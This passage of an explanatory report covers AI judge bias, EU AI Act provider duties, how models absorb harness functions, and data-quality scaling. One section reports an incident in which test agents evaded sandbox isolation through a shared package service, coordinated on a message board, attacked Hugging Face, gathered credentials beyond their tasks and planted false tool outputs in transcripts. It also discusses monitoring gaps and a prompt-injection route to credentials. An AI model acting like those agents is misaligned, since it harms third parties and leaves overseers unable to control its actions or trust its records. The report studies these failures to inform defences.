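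where the expected agreement is what two models of the same accuracy would reach by chance. It is 0 for models that agree no more than chance predicts and 1 for models that always agree.

The full measure uses the probability that each model assigns to every answer, but an example with single answers shows how it works. Suppose two models each answer 80% of a set of four-choice questions correctly. By chance, both would be correct on 64% of the questions and would choose the same wrong answer on 0.2 × 0.2 / 3, or about 1.3%. The expected agreement is therefore 65.3%. If they actually agree on 79%, their similarity is about 0.39.

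Goel and others then had language models grade the answers of other models. The judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after accounting for how accurate those models were. Earlier work had shown that models tend to favour their own answers, and this result extends the bias to similar models. Goel and others also found, like Kim, Garg and colleagues, that more capable models make more similar mistakes. In a separate experiment, a stronger model trained on a weaker model's labels improved more when the two knew different things.

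Kim, Garg and colleagues saw a related effect when they used one model's answers to grade others. Models that made the same mistakes as the judge received inflated scores. This supports the main result but doesn't exactly replicate it.

An accurate checker can therefore still be a poor choice for the shop, because a less accurate one with different weaknesses might catch more of the language model's consistent mistakes. To compare candidates, the shop should test them on mistakes the language model has made, as well as on deliberate errors.

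### Isolation that nobody had verified

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit faults in software. Each agent ran in its own sandbox, a virtual computer meant to cut it off from the internet and from other agents. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents nevertheless exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, which evaluates AI models, carried out the investigation with a researcher from the safety organisation Redwood Research.

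The only thing the agents shared was a service from which they could install software packages. According to METR, this service wasn't designed to keep its users' activity separate. In May, agents in earlier training runs had used it to leave notes for one another. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company had given all the agents the same login, and they didn't need to exploit a security flaw to set up this first message board. OpenAI had declared the service as a source of software but hadn't treated it as a connection between agents.

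The messages were available, but the people who could have acted on them didn't know what they meant. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that an internal team saw an agent using the board in late May. On 27 June, an alert led staff to link unusual network activity to the board, but those on call advised that the test didn't need to stop. The leaders who handled a security incident on 5 July didn't know the board's significance.

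OpenAI also had programs that monitor models' written reasoning, but it wasn't running them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI had already used what it knew about the incident to improve its monitors.

The records were not completely reliable. METR found that agents had deliberately inserted false tool outputs into at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts it examined, or about 7%. All the cases it noticed were small and obvious tests, but it couldn't rule out subtler ones. OpenAI states in its technical report that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs shown to its graders and monitors. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless they concern different records. Greenblatt (2026) adds in a summary of the investigation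 that the investigators saw no successful change to the master record after it was written.

The restriction on internet access failed because it applied to the agents but not to everything they could use. The package service could reach the internet to download software, and agents exploited faults in it to gain access themselves. Like the €50 refund limit, the restriction could be bypassed through other components able to act on the agents' behalf.

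Stopping and replacing individual parts had only a temporary effect. The agents' activity made the package service fail in early July, and OpenAI's rebuild of the service also erased the message board. Tests resumed on 7 July, and agents had created a new board by the next day. Most of these agents used an internal research model whose training had overlapped with the first board, and OpenAI believes that training had reinforced this kind of communication. The agent that started the new board later passed its work to another with the same task and a larger budget. The second agent became an orchestrator for the group, though nobody had designed it as one, and sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active.

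The incident also shows why narrow claims about individual agents may not describe what a group can do. Each test was supposed to measure what one agent could do. METR concludes that the group reached several milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. Assessing each agent separately, even accurately, would therefore have underestimated the group.

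The incident provides a test of Drexler's conditions as well. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* lists six that make collusion easier:

| Condition | In the July tests |
|---|---|
| Few actors | No: about 1,200 agents used the board |
| Collusion works without everyone | Yes: some agents refused, but the attack continued |
| Similar actors | Yes: most ran on one model and had the same aim |
| Free communication | Yes, once the board existed |
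| Repeated decisions and visible actions | Yes: agents posted results and built on them for days |
| Shared knowledge of all this | Largely: new arrivals could read the board |

Five of the six were present. Greenblatt attributes only about 5% of the activity to the second model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, so the group was far from diverse. Drexler could fairly reply that OpenAI hadn't built the kind of system he recommends, with critics in opposing roles. People who disagree with him can answer that OpenAI did intend to prevent communication, which is one of his main safeguards, and took weeks to realise how badly it had failed. The large number of agents didn't help either, because it gave the group more chances to find something useful, which every other agent could then copy.

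The agents' assignments were also bounded, which makes the incident harder for Drexler to explain. Each agent had one task, yet some began collecting passwords and access because these might be useful to the group. OpenAI links this to tasks that may have been impossible. The benchmark had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks mentioned on the board. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to take part. A task with a clear goal is therefore not bounded in practice if the agent can't reach the goal, has a very large budget and has no acceptable way to give up.

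None of this shows that agents in ordinary products behave the same way. OpenAI had removed safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. In a later test, it found that ChatGPT's harness and instructions could reduce the tendency to break into infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. This is the company's own measurement on one benchmark, but it suggests that the components around a model can restrain it considerably. Anyone who replaces the harness may therefore remove that restraint.

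METR's inquiry covered only the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. The investigators used AI agents, which were often unreliable, to analyse most of the transcripts.

### Who answers for the assembled system

When a system contains parts from several suppliers, people need to know who has to correct a fault. The EU's AI Act assigns most duties to the *provider*, which develops an AI system (or has it developed) and offers it or puts it into use under its own name. A *deployer* uses the system in its work and has fewer duties. The company that trained a general-purpose model is the provider of that model, but not automatically of every system that contains the model.

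Article 25 covers high-risk systems, such as those that assess job applicants or people's creditworthiness. Another company takes over the provider's duties if it does any of the following:

- It puts its own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
- It substantially modifies such a system, and the system remains high-risk.
- It changes the purpose of another AI system so that it becomes high-risk.

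The original provider then no longer counts as the provider of that system. It must still give the new provider the necessary information and technical access, unless it had clearly ruled out changing its system into a high-risk one. Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system to have written agreements with its component suppliers, so that it gets the information it needs to comply. Suppliers of free and open-source tools don't have to sign such agreements, but this exemption doesn't cover general-purpose models.

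These duties do not apply yet. They were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment to the Act, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force in July and postponed them. Systems with high-risk uses listed in the Act now have until 2 December 2027, and those built into regulated products such as machinery have until 2 August 2028. The delay also applies to Article 14, which requires that people can oversee high-risk systems.

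Separate rules apply to anyone who changes a model. Under European Commission guidelines from July 2025, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Its duties then cover only the modification. If the company can't find or estimate how much computation the original took, it uses a third of a fixed threshold instead. That threshold is 10²³ operations for most models and 10²⁵ for the most powerful class, which the Act describes as posing systemic risk.

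Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less than a third of the compute that went into the original training. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so a model with 30 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens needs about 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations, and a third of that is 6 × 10²³. If the shop trained the same model further on 50 million tokens of its own conversations, it would use about 9 × 10¹⁸ operations, almost 70,000 times less than the limit.

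Kang and colleagues point out that the Act's requirements mainly concern individual AI systems. The shop's agent and the payment company's agent may each work as specified but interpret "settle this refund" differently. Each agent has a provider, but it is less clear who has to check how the two work together.

### A change of model in the shop

Suppose the shop bought its assistant from a software firm that sells the product under the firm's own name. The firm is the system's provider and the shop is the deployer. The shop then replaces the language model with a cheaper one from a different company.

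This doesn't make the shop the provider of a model, because it hasn't changed any weights. The company that trained the new model is already its provider. Since August 2025, the Act has required such companies to inform businesses that build on their models about the models' abilities and limits.

The shop also doesn't take over the software firm's duties under Article 25, because answering questions about returns isn't a high-risk use. Who must compensate a customer for a wrong answer depends instead on contracts and national law.

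The answer changes if the assistant also judges whether customers can afford to pay in instalments, because assessing a person's creditworthiness is on the high-risk list. If the shop added this use itself, it became the provider by changing the system's purpose, whichever model it uses. If the software firm designed and assessed the assistant for credit decisions, the answer depends on whether switching to the new model counts as a substantial modification. The Act defines this as a change that the original assessment didn't foresee and that affects whether the system meets the requirements, or one that alters its intended purpose.

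The software firm could therefore assess several models in advance and list them as permitted replacements. Choosing one from the list wouldn't make the shop a provider. If the shop chose a model that isn't on the list, it would have to find out whether the system still complied, and Huyut's bank experiment suggests that neither model's results in a different harness would be enough to show this. The new model's supplier and the software firm can each describe their own part of the system, but neither has necessarily tested the parts together.

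A high-risk system already in use when the new duties begin is generally exempt until its design changes significantly. Replacing the model after that date could therefore end an older credit assistant's exemption.

### Keeping an inventory of the parts

To work out any of this, the shop needs to know what its system contains. Software companies already use a *software bill of materials*, a list of a product's components and their versions, mainly to find out which products contain a newly discovered flaw. CycloneDX and SPDX, two common formats for these lists, can now also describe AI models and datasets. From December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require an inventory of software components for most software and connected devices sold in the EU, but not a full account of how a model was trained.

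For the language model, the shop's inventory should give the exact version, because a vendor can update a model without changing its name. It should also list the supplier, the date of the last test, and the prompts and thresholds that engineers adjusted for that model. For the retriever, it should name the embedding models used for documents and for questions, since a mismatch between them caused the nine-day failure.

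A list of parts doesn't show what happened in a particular conversation. In *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026) note that outcomes often result from interactions among models, tools, stored memory and people. They therefore call for traceable tool use, tamper-evident logs and clear boundaries of responsibility.

An inventory can also list every part and still miss a connection. OpenAI knew that its agents used the package service. A more useful entry would have listed who could write to the service, who could read what they wrote, and what the service could reach. For the shop, the equivalent is a list of shared files, databases and logins, and the components that can use each one.

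An organisation also needs an inventory to stop a model, because it can only shut down the copies it knows about. By 23 July, OpenAI's staff had reported shutting down all work that used the family of internal models behind the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, they found another version from the same family six days later and shut that down too.

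## How methods built around models are absorbed into them

Developers sometimes train a model to do a component's job and then remove the component. The system keeps the function, but people can no longer inspect or exchange it separately. If this happened to most components, the benefits of replaceable parts would only be temporary.

### Four paths of innovation

Schiestle and Imbrie sort advances in AI by where they begin and what they lead to:

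| | Leads to a new model | Leads to a new system |
|---|---|---|
| Advance in a model | successive winners of the ImageNet image-recognition contest, 2012 to 2017 | language models that learn from text in their input, leading to prompting techniques and retrieval |
| Advance in a system | AlphaGo's two networks, leading to the single network of AlphaGo Zero | retrieval from an index of passages, leading to retrieval from a graph of linked facts |

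Schiestle and Imbrie's argument depends mostly on the claim that models absorb methods first developed for the systems built around them. For example, a prompting technique that a university group invents can end up in the training of the next large model. If this didn't happen, better models would still make better systems possible, but work on systems would lead only to more systems. Schiestle and Imbrie support the claim with a few prominent cases, which show that models do absorb such methods but not how often.

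### Two Go networks become one

AlphaGo, the DeepMind system that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, contained two neural networks. The policy network proposed promising moves, and the value network estimated the chance of winning from a given position. A tree search, written as ordinary code, looked ahead through possible continuations and used both networks to choose a move. The networks first learned from games between human experts.

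AlphaGo Zero (2017) had a single network with two outputs, one for moves and one for the chance of winning. It learned only by playing against itself. According to Schiestle and Imbrie, it surpassed AlphaGo after 72 hours of training and then won all 100 games between them. It used four of Google's AI chips on one machine, while AlphaGo used 48 across several machines. Sharing one network made learning more efficient, because what the network learned about a position helped with both outputs. DeepMind also stopped using human games, so the merger was not the only change.

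Schiestle and Imbrie don't discuss the merger's drawbacks, but some can be inferred from the design. Engineers can still read the two outputs separately, so they lose little ability to inspect the system. But they can't replace the part that judges positions without affecting the part that proposes moves, because both depend on the same layers. The tree search remained outside the network, so AlphaGo Zero is still a compound system by Schiestle and Imbrie's definition, with one model instead of two.

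### A prompt becomes a habit

Language models often solve hard problems better when they write out intermediate steps, because each step becomes part of the input for the next. In chain-of-thought prompting, a person or a template adds an instruction to reason step by step. In 2024, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train its o1 model to reason in steps without the instruction.

OpenAI reported that o1 outperformed the company's earlier models in competition mathematics, programming and advanced science, and that o1's results improved when it had more time to reason. Noam Brown, a researcher at the company, suggested that raising the cost of a query from $0.01 to $0.15 could replace an increase in training costs from $1 billion to $10 billion. Schiestle and Imbrie point out that enough queries could cancel out the saving. On Brown's figures, this would happen after about 64 billion queries.

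With the template, users could read the model's steps, reword the instruction, or try it with another vendor's model. OpenAI hid o1's reasoning from users, but training a model to reason doesn't require this, since DeepSeek's R1 reasons in a similar way and shows its steps. Exchangeability is harder to keep, because the online shop can delete a template in seconds but can't remove a trained behavior from a vendor's model or move it to a different one.

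### Searching and answering with one model

In an ordinary retrieval system, an embedding model processes a question to find passages, and the language model processes it again to write an answer. OneGen, a design from researchers with the Chinese company Ant Group, uses one model for both. It uses the language model's internal representation of the question as the search query, and the same model produces the document representations.

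This avoids processing the question twice. OneGen performed competitively on several benchmarks, but there was not yet evidence of widespread use when Schiestle and Imbrie wrote about it in July 2025. The documents stay outside the model, so the shop could still update its help pages and read the passages used for an answer.

The drawback, again an inference from the design, is that the shop would have to rebuild the index whenever it replaced its language model, which a separate retriever makes unnecessary. If it kept the old index, the new model's questions would not match the old model's documents, as in the nine-day failure. Cohere's Command R models are a compromise, because the company trained them to work well with retrieved passages but kept its retrieval models separate.

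Developers sometimes want a part to be hard to remove. Schiestle and Imbrie describe how researchers at the Center for AI Safety began with removable control vectors and then developed "circuit breakers", which use similar internal representations during training to interrupt harmful outputs. Building the safeguard into the model makes it harder for a company to adjust for one customer, but it also means an attacker can't disable it just by removing the software around the model.

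### Whether better models need simpler harnesses

If models absorb what harnesses do, a complex harness should help the best models least. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with five Qwen and five DeepSeek models of different strengths. Each model ran in both a minimal harness, mini-SWE-agent, and a full product, OpenCode. The three benchmarks were SWE-bench Pro (repairing faults), ProgramBench (rebuilding a program from scratch) and GitTaskBench (varied tasks that require using existing software projects).

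On 300 repair tasks, OpenCode's advantage over mini-SWE-agent fell from 6 percentage points with the weakest Qwen model to 2.67 with the strongest. The DeepSeek results were less regular. OpenCode hardly helped the oldest model, helped the intermediate ones more, and scored 34.3% with the newest, against 33.7% for mini-SWE-agent. Hu and colleagues suggest that a very weak model can't use a complex harness, while a strong one can do many repairs without it.

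These differences are small, and the decline for Qwen could be partly chance. By the rough formula based on Liu and Han's data, a comparison on 300 tasks reliably detects only differences of about 6 points or more. Public results from SWE-bench Verified show a larger drop. The OpenHands harness led mini-SWE-agent by 13.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet but by only 5.5 points with Claude 4 Sonnet. The stronger model left less room for improvement, but this doesn't fully explain the drop, because OpenHands's lead also fell from 29% to 16% when measured as a percentage of the tasks that mini-SWE-agent failed.

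The pattern reversed on open-ended work. On ProgramBench, only the newest models, Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, consistently did better in OpenCode. On GitTaskBench, the advantage appeared from Qwen3.6-Max and DeepSeek-V3.1 onward. Repairs follow a fairly fixed routine and usually affect a few files, whereas rebuilding a program can require tens of thousands of lines of code. Hu and colleagues also suspect that developers have trained recent models specifically on repair tasks. If so, these models may have learned the routine for repairs but not a general ability to organise large projects.

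### Which components helped

Hu and colleagues then added components to mini-SWE-agent one at a time and measured the change in its score on all 200 ProgramBench tasks:

| Added component | Qwen3.7-Max | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Tools for reading, writing, editing and finding files | +4.57 | +3.54 |
| Planning with a task list | small gain | small gain |
| Context compression | −4.86 | −3.85 |
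| General subagents | lower | lower |
| Task-specific subagents | +5.91 | +4.46 |
| All components together | +7.37 | +6.21 |

Subagents are helpers that receive part of a task and report back. General subagents had roles such as requirements analysis and architecture design. Task-specific subagents studied how the original program behaved, compared the new program with it and reviewed the result. Context compression shortened or summarised earlier messages. It cut the text sent to the models by 54% and 77%, but probably removed requirements they still needed. The full version also included written guides the model could open when necessary, which helped DeepSeek more than Qwen.

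The two most helpful components raised Qwen's score by a combined 10.48 points when tested separately, but all the components together raised it by only 7.37. Some of the benefits probably overlap, and the full harness includes the two components that lowered the score on their own. Hu and colleagues report no version without those two, so a smaller harness might have done better.

The small gain from the task list fits the idea that recent models already plan for themselves. But Hu and colleagues turned off extended reasoning for every model, so the models couldn't use all the planning ability they had from training. With reasoning on, the list might help even less.

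Much of the improvement came from exploring the original program more sensibly. In one task, the basic agent ran the original 133 times, and its new version passed 25% of the tests. With all the components, the agent ran the original 43 times and passed 68%. In another task, the basic agent ran the original 3 times and passed 62%, while the agent with all the components ran it 45 times and passed 75%. A model could plausibly learn when to stop exploring.

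### Each step is easy, but the strategy is not

Gai, Block and Risteski (2026), in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, argue that a model may be able to do every step of a strategy but not carry out the whole strategy by itself. Their example is finding a route through a network of one-way streets. Checking whether a street leads directly from one junction to another takes a single lookup, but deciding whether any route connects two distant junctions requires combining many lookups.

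A harness can find every junction reachable from a starting point by using a model that only identifies which streets lead onwards from a given junction. The harness keeps a list of the junctions it has reached, asks the model about each one, adds any new junctions to the list and repeats this until it finds no more. With *N* junctions, it needs at most *N*² lookups and memory proportional to *N*.

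A model without the harness has to reach the answer from the whole map. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so between one written token and the next it can perform only a fixed number of successive rounds of computation, however large the map is. The theorem of Gai and colleagues turns this into a formal limit:

if NL ⊄ TC⁰, no such model can answer the route question correctly for every map.

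TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve if their size grows no faster than some power of the input's length. The circuits' gates can perform basic logic and take majority votes. NL contains the problems that a computer can solve with very little memory if it is allowed to guess correctly at each step. The route question is one of the hardest problems in NL, because every other problem in NL can be translated into it. If a model in TC⁰ could answer it, TC⁰ would therefore contain all of NL. Most researchers believe this is impossible, but nobody has proved it.

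The theorem also covers a model that writes a short chain of thought. If the model has *a* possible symbols and writes *c* log₂(*n* + 1) of them for an input of length *n*, the number of possible chains is

*a*^(*c* log₂(*n* + 1)) = (*n* + 1)^(*c* log₂ *a*).

For fixed *a* and *c*, the number of possible chains is only a power of the input's length, so a circuit could check them all at the same time with just two more layers. The short chain therefore doesn't take the model outside TC⁰. This argument fails for much longer chains, because their number grows too fast.

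The theorem assumes standard limits on numerical precision, a fixed number of layers and a model whose size grows at most as a power of the input's length. It also requires correct answers on all maps, however large. It doesn't rule out a model that is right on every map a user is likely to supply, or one that reasons for thousands of tokens, as current models can.

### How size and longer reasoning help

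To test whether training can transfer a strategy, Gai and colleagues trained "student" models to imitate records of a "teacher", which was a model in a harness. One teacher used a search program and solved 99% of small box-pushing puzzles of a familiar kind. Students of the same size as the teacher's model did much worse, and neither more records nor longer training closed the gap. Increasing the students' size from 0.1 million to several million parameters narrowed the gap from 65 to 13 percentage points. When the teacher used a different search method, the largest students outperformed it.

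Models also did better without a harness when they had learned to write out more of their reasoning. On arithmetic problems with 20 steps, a model that had learned to write out 19 or 20 of the steps did as well alone as in a harness, while models that had learned to write out only a few did far worse alone. This is consistent with the o1 case, where trained reasoning replaced a prompt but the model still wrote out its steps.

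In a more realistic test, a harness made up to 85 calls to Qwen3-1.7B for each competition mathematics problem and combined the attempts. It solved 43.6% of the problems, while student models trained to reproduce the process in one response levelled off near 36%. A larger student, with 4 billion parameters, surpassed the harness, but this is weaker evidence that it learned the strategy, because a larger model is probably better at mathematics to begin with.

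The experiments fit the theorem but don't confirm that it explains the gaps, because the theorem concerns inputs that can grow without limit and the puzzles had only 25 squares.

### Removing a harness after training

Ye, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Zero*, had more success at moving a harness's benefits into a model. They gave a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, the guidance from a specialised harness and had it correct Qwen3.5-9B's actions one at a time. They then trained the smaller model on the corrected records and tested it in a minimal harness. These are its success rates in percent:

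| | Spreadsheets | Using apps | Chemistry | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal harness, before training | 31.0 | 26.8 | 12.0 | 23.3 |
| Specialised harness, before training | 39.0 | 48.2 | 38.0 | 41.7 |
| Minimal harness, after training | 44.0 | 58.9 | 30.0 | 44.3 |

After training, the model scored 2.6 points higher on average than it had with the specialised harness. That difference could be chance, because Ye and colleagues ran each test only once, on 100 spreadsheet tasks, 100 chemistry tasks and 56 groups of three app tasks. But the 21-point gain over the untrained model is large. The trained model also used fewer tokens, because it ran without the specialised harness's long instructions.

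This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the model still worked in a loop, running commands and reading the results, so it could take many steps. It mainly had to learn routines such as inspecting a spreadsheet before changing it. In chemistry, the specialised harness supplied knowledge of reactions and a program that checked proposed molecules, and the trained model remained 8 points behind that harness.

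The form of the training records mattered too. When Ye and colleagues trained the small model on records of GPT-5.6 Sol's work in the specialised chemistry harness, its score fell from 12% to 3%. The model kept calling tools that the minimal harness didn't have.

Once a model has learned a routine, the old component can hinder it. *Training with Harnesses* (2026) reports that a model trained with a draft-and-check harness learned to compare possible criminal charges on its own, and that reattaching the harness steered it towards obvious but wrong charges. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a harness that cleared the context because Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish too early as it neared its context limit. Claude Opus 4.5 didn't do this, so clearing the context no longer served a purpose.

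### Which parts are likely to remain

These cases suggest that models are most likely to absorb routines that stay the same from task to task and whose results developers can score during training. Examples include reasoning in steps, planning, and deciding when to search or retry. The 2025 survey *Beyond Pipelines* describes planning, tool use and memory moving from external code into models. For tools, however, only the decision to use them moves. In Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design*, letting Claude Opus 4.6 filter the outputs of its tools raised its accuracy on a web research benchmark from 45.3% to 61.6%, but the tools stayed outside the model.

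By this reasoning, the shop's query router will probably disappear, because a good language model can recognise a refund request and choose the right tool itself. The order lookup will stay, because a model can't learn from training which day last week a kettle was delivered. The returns policy could be absorbed or stay separate. A model could memorise the 30-day limit, but changing it to 14 days would then require more training, so Parnas's advice to isolate decisions that are likely to change favours keeping the policy outside the model.

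Permissions should stay outside the model for a different reason. Unlike components that make up for a model's weaknesses, which become less useful as models improve, permissions limit what a model can do and may become more important. In an early design of the service that *Scaling Managed Agents* describes, code that Claude wrote ran in the same place as login credentials. An attacker could have hidden instructions in a document that made Claude read those credentials. Anthropic moved the credentials to a separate store that this code can't reach. It considered giving Claude more limited credentials, but that would have relied on assumptions about what Claude couldn't do with them.

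A model can learn to check its own work, which may remove many simple errors, but an external check is still needed because the model is likely to repeat its own misunderstandings. Anthropic used separate agents to produce and evaluate work in a harness for long programming tasks. Agents built on similar models can share errors too, so the shop's safest check on a refund is still ordinary code that compares the amount and delivery date with the order record.

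## How much better data can replace scale

In Ye and colleagues' chemistry test, training made a small model better or worse depending on the form of the records. The choice of text matters just as much in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict trillions of tokens. Developers can improve a model by increasing its *scale*, meaning the computation, parameters and data used to train it, or by choosing better text and using the same amount of computation. Better text can save a lot of computation, but how much depends on the task, and the saving shrinks as total computation grows.

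### What developers do to the text

Most training text starts as web pages from Common Crawl, a public archive. Developers first use simple rules to discard pages that are repetitive or in the wrong language, then score the rest with a classifier and keep the best. *From Data to Device* (2026), which describes a small German-first model, reports the numbers for one crawl. Of 2.3 billion documents, the language filter kept 19.2 million, and later filters cut that to 3.6 million. Removing duplicates left 1.9 million, fewer than one in a thousand of the original documents.

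Duplicate pages waste computation and encourage a model to memorise, but the number of copies can also indicate a page's quality. In *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025) drew samples from a filtered web collection and trained a model with 7 billion parameters on each. The model trained on a random sample averaged 44.4 on 22 tasks, while one trained on a sample that kept whole groups of duplicates together averaged only 34.1. A third model averaged 45.8 after training on one copy of each page that had appeared at least seven times, a rule that discarded over 96% of the documents. Pages that many sites copy seem to be better than average, although a model gains little from training on the copies.

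Developers also choose a mixture of sources. DeepMind's 2022 model Chinchilla took 55% of its training tokens from two general collections of web pages, 30% from books and 1% from Wikipedia. Because the sources differ in size, its training covered Wikipedia 3.4 times but only three-quarters of the books. Developers normally fix the mixture before training, though FlexOlmo's separately trained experts let them change it later.

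Finally, developers can have a language model write new text. A model produced 1.9 trillion of the 6.3 trillion tokens in Nvidia's Nemotron-CC collection by rephrasing web pages. It rewrote the worst pages once and the best pages in five styles, which increased the share of good text.

### The Chinchilla formula

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and measured each one's loss. A model's loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. They found that the results roughly followed

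*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^*α* + *B*/*D*^*β*,

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is a floor that no model can go below, because even a perfect predictor can't know exactly what a writer will put next. The second term is the loss from having a model of limited size, and the third is the loss from training it on limited text. The published constants are *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, *α* = 0.34 and *β* = 0.28.

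Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and learned from 1.4 trillion tokens, so its predicted loss is

1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94.

The simplest way to add data quality to the formula is to treat it as a multiplier, *q*, on the number of tokens. If *q* is 2, the model learns as much from each token as from two ordinary ones, and the last term becomes *B*/(2*D*)^*β*. This lowers Chinchilla's predicted loss by 0.029, so the model typically gives the right token a probability about 3% higher. DeepMind would have needed about 3.5 times as many parameters to get the same reduction with the original text.

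That figure overstates the saving, because a developer can add text as well as enlarge the model. Training a model with *N* parameters on *D* tokens takes about 6*ND* operations. If each token is worth *q* ordinary tokens, the effective number of tokens is *D*′ = *qD*, and training takes 6*ND*′/*q* operations. Any combination of model size and effective tokens therefore needs 1/*q* as much computation as it would with ordinary text. Doubling the quality of the data halves the computation needed to reach a given loss, if enough text is available.

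### Checking the constants

The constants were partly wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) at the research group Epoch AI recovered 240 of the original results from the colours of the dots in a published chart and fitted the formula again. They found that Hoffmann and colleagues' fitting program had stopped too early and that the original paper had rounded *β* too much. The original formula recommends about 70 tokens per parameter, but DeepMind trained Chinchilla on 20, which is consistent with the new fit.

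*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) provides another check, since it fits the formula to results from a different collection of web text, called C4. These are the predictions for Chinchilla's size and number of tokens:

| Constants | Floor | Parameter term | Data term | Fall in loss if *q* = 2 | Parameters for the same fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, published | 1.690 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 0.029 | 3.5 times |
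| Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | 1.693 | 0.085 | 0.142 | 0.025 | 2.9 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.817 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 0.017 | 1.9 times |
| Fit to C4 | 1.869 | 0.078 | 0.077 | 0.017 | 2.0 times |

The last two agree closely, so doubling data quality probably helps about as much as doubling the parameters at this size. They also imply that even perfect data could lower the loss by no more than the data term, which is less than 0.08.

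*Scaling Laws Revisited* (2025) adds a similar quality parameter to the formula. But using a single multiplier means assuming that better text helps all tasks and model sizes equally, and stays just as useful when a model trains on it again. The multiplier also leaves the loss floor unchanged, although some text is easier to predict, so the losses of models trained and tested on different text aren't comparable. Even for ordinary text, the formula fits the runs used to derive it better than it predicts much larger ones, according to *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026).

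### Changing only the data

Microsoft's phi-1, released in 2023, made many people optimistic about data quality. It had 1.3 billion parameters and was trained on about 7 billion tokens of filtered code and textbook-style lessons, some of which GPT-3.5 wrote. It solved about half the short programming problems in a common benchmark, a remarkable result for its size. A year earlier, Sorscher and others had argued, from theory and experiments with image classifiers, that discarding the right examples can make errors fall faster than a formula like Chinchilla's predicts. They found it best to keep the hard examples when data are plentiful and the easy ones when data are scarce.

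Microsoft kept phi-1's training text private, so outsiders couldn't tell how much of the model's success came from the text rather than the rest of the recipe. In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) isolated the effect of the data by changing it and keeping the rest of the recipe the same. They ran 416 experiments on models with 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, and published a pool of 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl along with their code, datasets and models.

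DataComp-LM started from RefinedWeb, an existing method that filters web pages with simple rules and removes duplicates. A model with 1.4 billion parameters trained on the resulting data scored 27.5 on 22 tasks, on a scale where guessing scores 0 and perfect answers score 100. Adding a filter that kept the pages other pages link to most lowered the score to 26.1. Keeping the pages that a language model judged helpful instead raised it to 28.6. A much simpler classifier based on words and pairs of words worked best, with a score of 30.2.

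The choice of text used to train the classifier mattered a great deal. In tests of models with 7 billion parameters, a classifier trained on Wikipedia articles led to a score of 35.7, while one trained on answers to questions, including posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply, led to 41.0. Human judgements of quality helped little. Adding books, Wikipedia and other sources thought to be better raised scores by 1 to 2 points for weakly filtered web text but lowered them by 1.2 points for the best filtered text.

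Li, Fang and colleagues called the result DCLM-Baseline. They added code and mathematics to it and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2.6 trillion tokens. The model scored 64% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. Meta's Llama 3 8B used 6.6 times as much training computation and scored 66%, though the two models differ in more than their data. Microsoft's Phi-3, whose training text is also private, scored 70%.

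*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), a study from Apple, measures more directly how much better data reduces the computation needed for training. The researchers scored web pages by their similarity to example questions from ten benchmarks and kept the top 10%. They trained more than 500 models and worked out how much computation each dataset needed to reach the same accuracy. The selected pages needed 4.7 times less computation than the pool they came from and 1.8 times less than DCLM-Baseline, which implies that DCLM-Baseline needs about 2.6 times less than the pool. The pool had already been filtered with RefinedWeb's rules, so the reduction compared with raw web pages could be larger.

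The saving on individual tasks varied widely around the average. In a second pool, it was 10.4 times for school science questions but 1.8 times for a test of which noun a pronoun refers to. Facts about science are concentrated in certain pages, so a filter can find them, whereas a model can learn about pronouns from almost any text. The gains from DCLM-Baseline were also uneven. For a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, it raised the MMLU score from 54.6% to 63.1% but slightly lowered the scores on two tests of general knowledge, so *q* was no more than 1 on those tests.

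### Running out of good text

A strict filter leaves less text, so a developer with a large budget must either repeat it or add worse text. Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024) studied this choice in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, using models that match images to captions. They started with 128 million image-caption pairs and a popular filter that keeps about 10% of them. After 128 million training examples, the model trained on the filtered set scored 7.5 percentage points higher across 18 tasks than the model trained on the unfiltered set. After 450 million, it scored lower, because it had seen each filtered pair more than 30 times.

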